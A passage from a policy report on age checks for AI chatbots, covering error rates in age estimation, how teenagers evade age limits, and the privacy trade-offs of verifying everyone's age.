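| 17.0 | 69% | 38% | 84% | 68% |
| 14.5 | 96% | 55% | Over 99% | 87% |

With a two-year error, the company would put the 17-year-old in the wrong band more often than in the right one. But adding bands doesn't change her chance of getting the adult version, which stays at 31% because the line at 18 hasn't moved. The new mistakes, which happen another 31% of the time, all put her in a younger group. The 14.5-year-old still has a 4% chance of getting the adult version, with a 19% chance of landing among the 16- and 17-year-olds and a 23% chance of landing among the under-13s.

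The extra errors matter more when the bands differ more. Under Adam's Law, a 14-year-old whom a company mistakes for 16 may get a chatbot with more memory, and her parents may lose an off switch, but the limits on time and romance stay the same. If the older band also allowed romantic role-play, a 19% error would be much more serious. Lawmakers who want several bands should therefore keep the differences between neighbouring bands small, or save large differences for ages that companies can check more reliably.

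Errors in age estimation are partly systematic. Some systems overestimate young people's ages on average, and a girl who looks 20 today will still look 20 in another selfie tomorrow, so repeating the scan helps little.

Errors in declared and documented ages don't follow this pattern. A typed birthdate is exact if the user is honest but can be off by any amount if she isn't, and nearly everyone who lies does so to get in. Ofcom found in 2022 that about a third of 8-to-17-year-olds with a social media profile had an adult age on it. A genuine document gives the right age even the day before a birthday. Document checks fail when somebody borrows a document or when an adult has none to show. *Child safety vs privacy*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that 2.6 million Americans have no government identification and that 34.5 million have none that is up to date.

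A company can reduce dangerous errors by leaving a margin, as American tobacco sellers do. Suppose it gives the adult version automatically only to people it estimates to be 21 or over, instead of 18 or over, and asks the rest for proof of age. With a two-year error, the chance that a 17.0-year-old gets through falls from 31% to about 2%, but the share of 20.0-year-olds who have to prove their age rises from 16% to 69%.

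The right margin depends on the function. Asking many 20-year-olds for proof of age is a modest burden if it keeps 17-year-olds out of explicit role-play. Help with a history essay doesn't justify any age check. A chatbot should offer a user in crisis the same help whatever age the company thinks she is.

### Evasion and moves to other services

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Platforms that fail to do so face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but the law does not punish children. By mid-January 2026, the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

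That number may overstate the rule's effect, because one child can have several accounts and can open new ones. *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* (Schaefer, 2026) cites a study in which as many as 85% of young Australians had been able to get around the rule. Melchior, in the ICT&health interview, says early evidence suggests that young people's use of social media has fallen even though many under-16s still have access. Both could be true, since a teenager who keeps one secret account may spend less time on it than she used to spend on three. Melchior wants to judge the rule over years, and concludes that platforms should not run the age checks themselves.

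The Australian rule does not cover standalone chatbots, so it can't show how teenagers would respond to losing access to one. Surveys do show that age limits in AI services' terms don't keep children out. In the French survey, 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they regularly used AI companions, even though, as Galissaire notes, most of these services' terms restrict access for children under 13.

Evasion may be a bigger problem for chatbots than for social media. A teenager who switches to an obscure social network finds that her friends aren't there, and if enough of them leave the main platforms, she has less reason to stay on those too. An AI companion needs no other users, so one on an offshore website can be just as absorbing, and the site's owner may ignore a foreign regulator. Users can also get around a rule that applies in only one country by using a virtual private network, which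 makes them appear to be in another. When the UK began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025, Proton VPN reported a rise of more than 1,400% in hourly sign-ups, though many of the new customers were surely adults.

A teenager with a decent laptop can also download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it, and use it without an account. The chatbot would probably be less capable than the leading commercial ones, and nobody would check her age or notice if she wrote about suicide. It is unclear how many minors do this. It takes some technical skill, though simple apps now handle most of the installation.

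The EU panel warned that strict limits might "shift risks to less regulated environments". Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how many people move and how much worse the alternative is. Suppose a restricted chatbot halves the harm that teenagers would otherwise suffer, and an offshore one doubles it. The restriction then reduces total harm as long as fewer than a third of them move. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a rule can do good despite a lot of evasion. The restriction does less good if the teenagers who move are the lonely ones already most at risk, which seems likely after a ban on companion chatbots.

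A rule that many people break can still change what families consider normal. Schaefer reports that the panel compared age limits to the bans on corporal punishment in Germany and Sweden, which were hard to enforce but changed how parents behaved. Parents may find it easier to refuse a 12-year-old an AI companion if the law sets a higher minimum age.

### The case against checking everyone

To find the minors on a service, a company has to check adults' ages too, which is the main objection from civil liberties groups. Joe Mullin of the EFF told Transformer that "there's no form of age verification that is not privacy invasive." A store of passport scans attracts hackers, and a government could use it to link people's names to questions they asked a chatbot in private. In October 2025, Discord, a chat service, said that a breach at an outside contractor may have exposed about 70,000 users'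 identity photos, collected largely to settle disputes about age.

Ambrose, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, proposes that phones and computers offer an optional "child flag". A parent would switch it on once, and any service with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child. Other adults would not have to do anything or provide any information.

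The flag is a good idea for families who would use it, but it treats every other child as an adult. If half of parents switched it on, half of children would have no protection, probably including many with the least attentive parents. The tiny share of teenagers on Snapchat with a linked parent suggests that half might be too high an estimate. California's signal addresses this by making age entry part of device setup, so that even a busy parent has to enter something. Adults also have to enter an age, but they don't have to prove it.

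Supporters of stricter age checks point out that society already accepts them offline. At a hearing in September 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn gave films, alcohol, tobacco and strip clubs as examples. At the same hearing Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.AI over her son's death, asked for proper age verification to keep under-18s off such chatbots. Online and offline checks serve the same purpose, but an online check may keep a copy of a person's ID, while a bouncer who glances at a driving licence, as Transformer notes, does not.

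Cryptography can make online checks more like the bouncer's. With a zero-knowledge proof, a user can prove that she is over 18 without revealing her name or birthdate. The European Commission's panel wants this to be standard, and the EU has built an age-verification app that countries can adapt. But the app needs trusted bodies to issue proofs of age, and in July 2026 many countries had not named any. It was also designed to prove that somebody is over 18. A system with several age bands would need bodies that can certify the age of a 13-year-old, who may have no identity document of her own.

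Alexis Hancock, the EFF's director of engineering, prefers such proofs to document uploads but told Transformer that they leave a privacy gap. If a person is under 18 one week and over 18 the next, the checker could record the change in a profile of that person. A service that checks daily would learn the person's exact birthday. Each additional age band adds another change that can be recorded, so a law with several bands needs stronger limits on what data companies may keep.

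Courts have begun to require this kind of detail. In August 2026, France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for under-15s. According to Inside Privacy, the Council found that the ban restricted free expression disproportionately and, separately, that Parliament had failed to provide privacy safeguards for the age checks the ban would need. The US Supreme Court was more accepting of age checks in *Paxton*, but that case concerned pornography.

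The KIDS Act's approach could avoid age checks for most people. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the Act's safety duties apply unless the provider has established that a user is over 18. An adult who wants help with a tax form could use the protected version without proving her age, while one who wants an AI romantic companion would have to show that she is an adult. A minor whom the company can't identify would get the protected version, so errors would fall mostly on adults, who can correct them by proving their age.

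This works only if the protected version is good enough for ordinary adult use. If it blocks discussion of sex, illness or violent history, most adults will prove their age anyway, and the company will hold almost as much data as it would under a universal check. Companies may even want that result, since they can sell more to verified adults. In Schaefer's article, Galissaire also objects that restricting access only for children weakens the incentive to redesign products. She argues that requiring safety for all users would put more pressure on companies whose business depends on holding people's attention.
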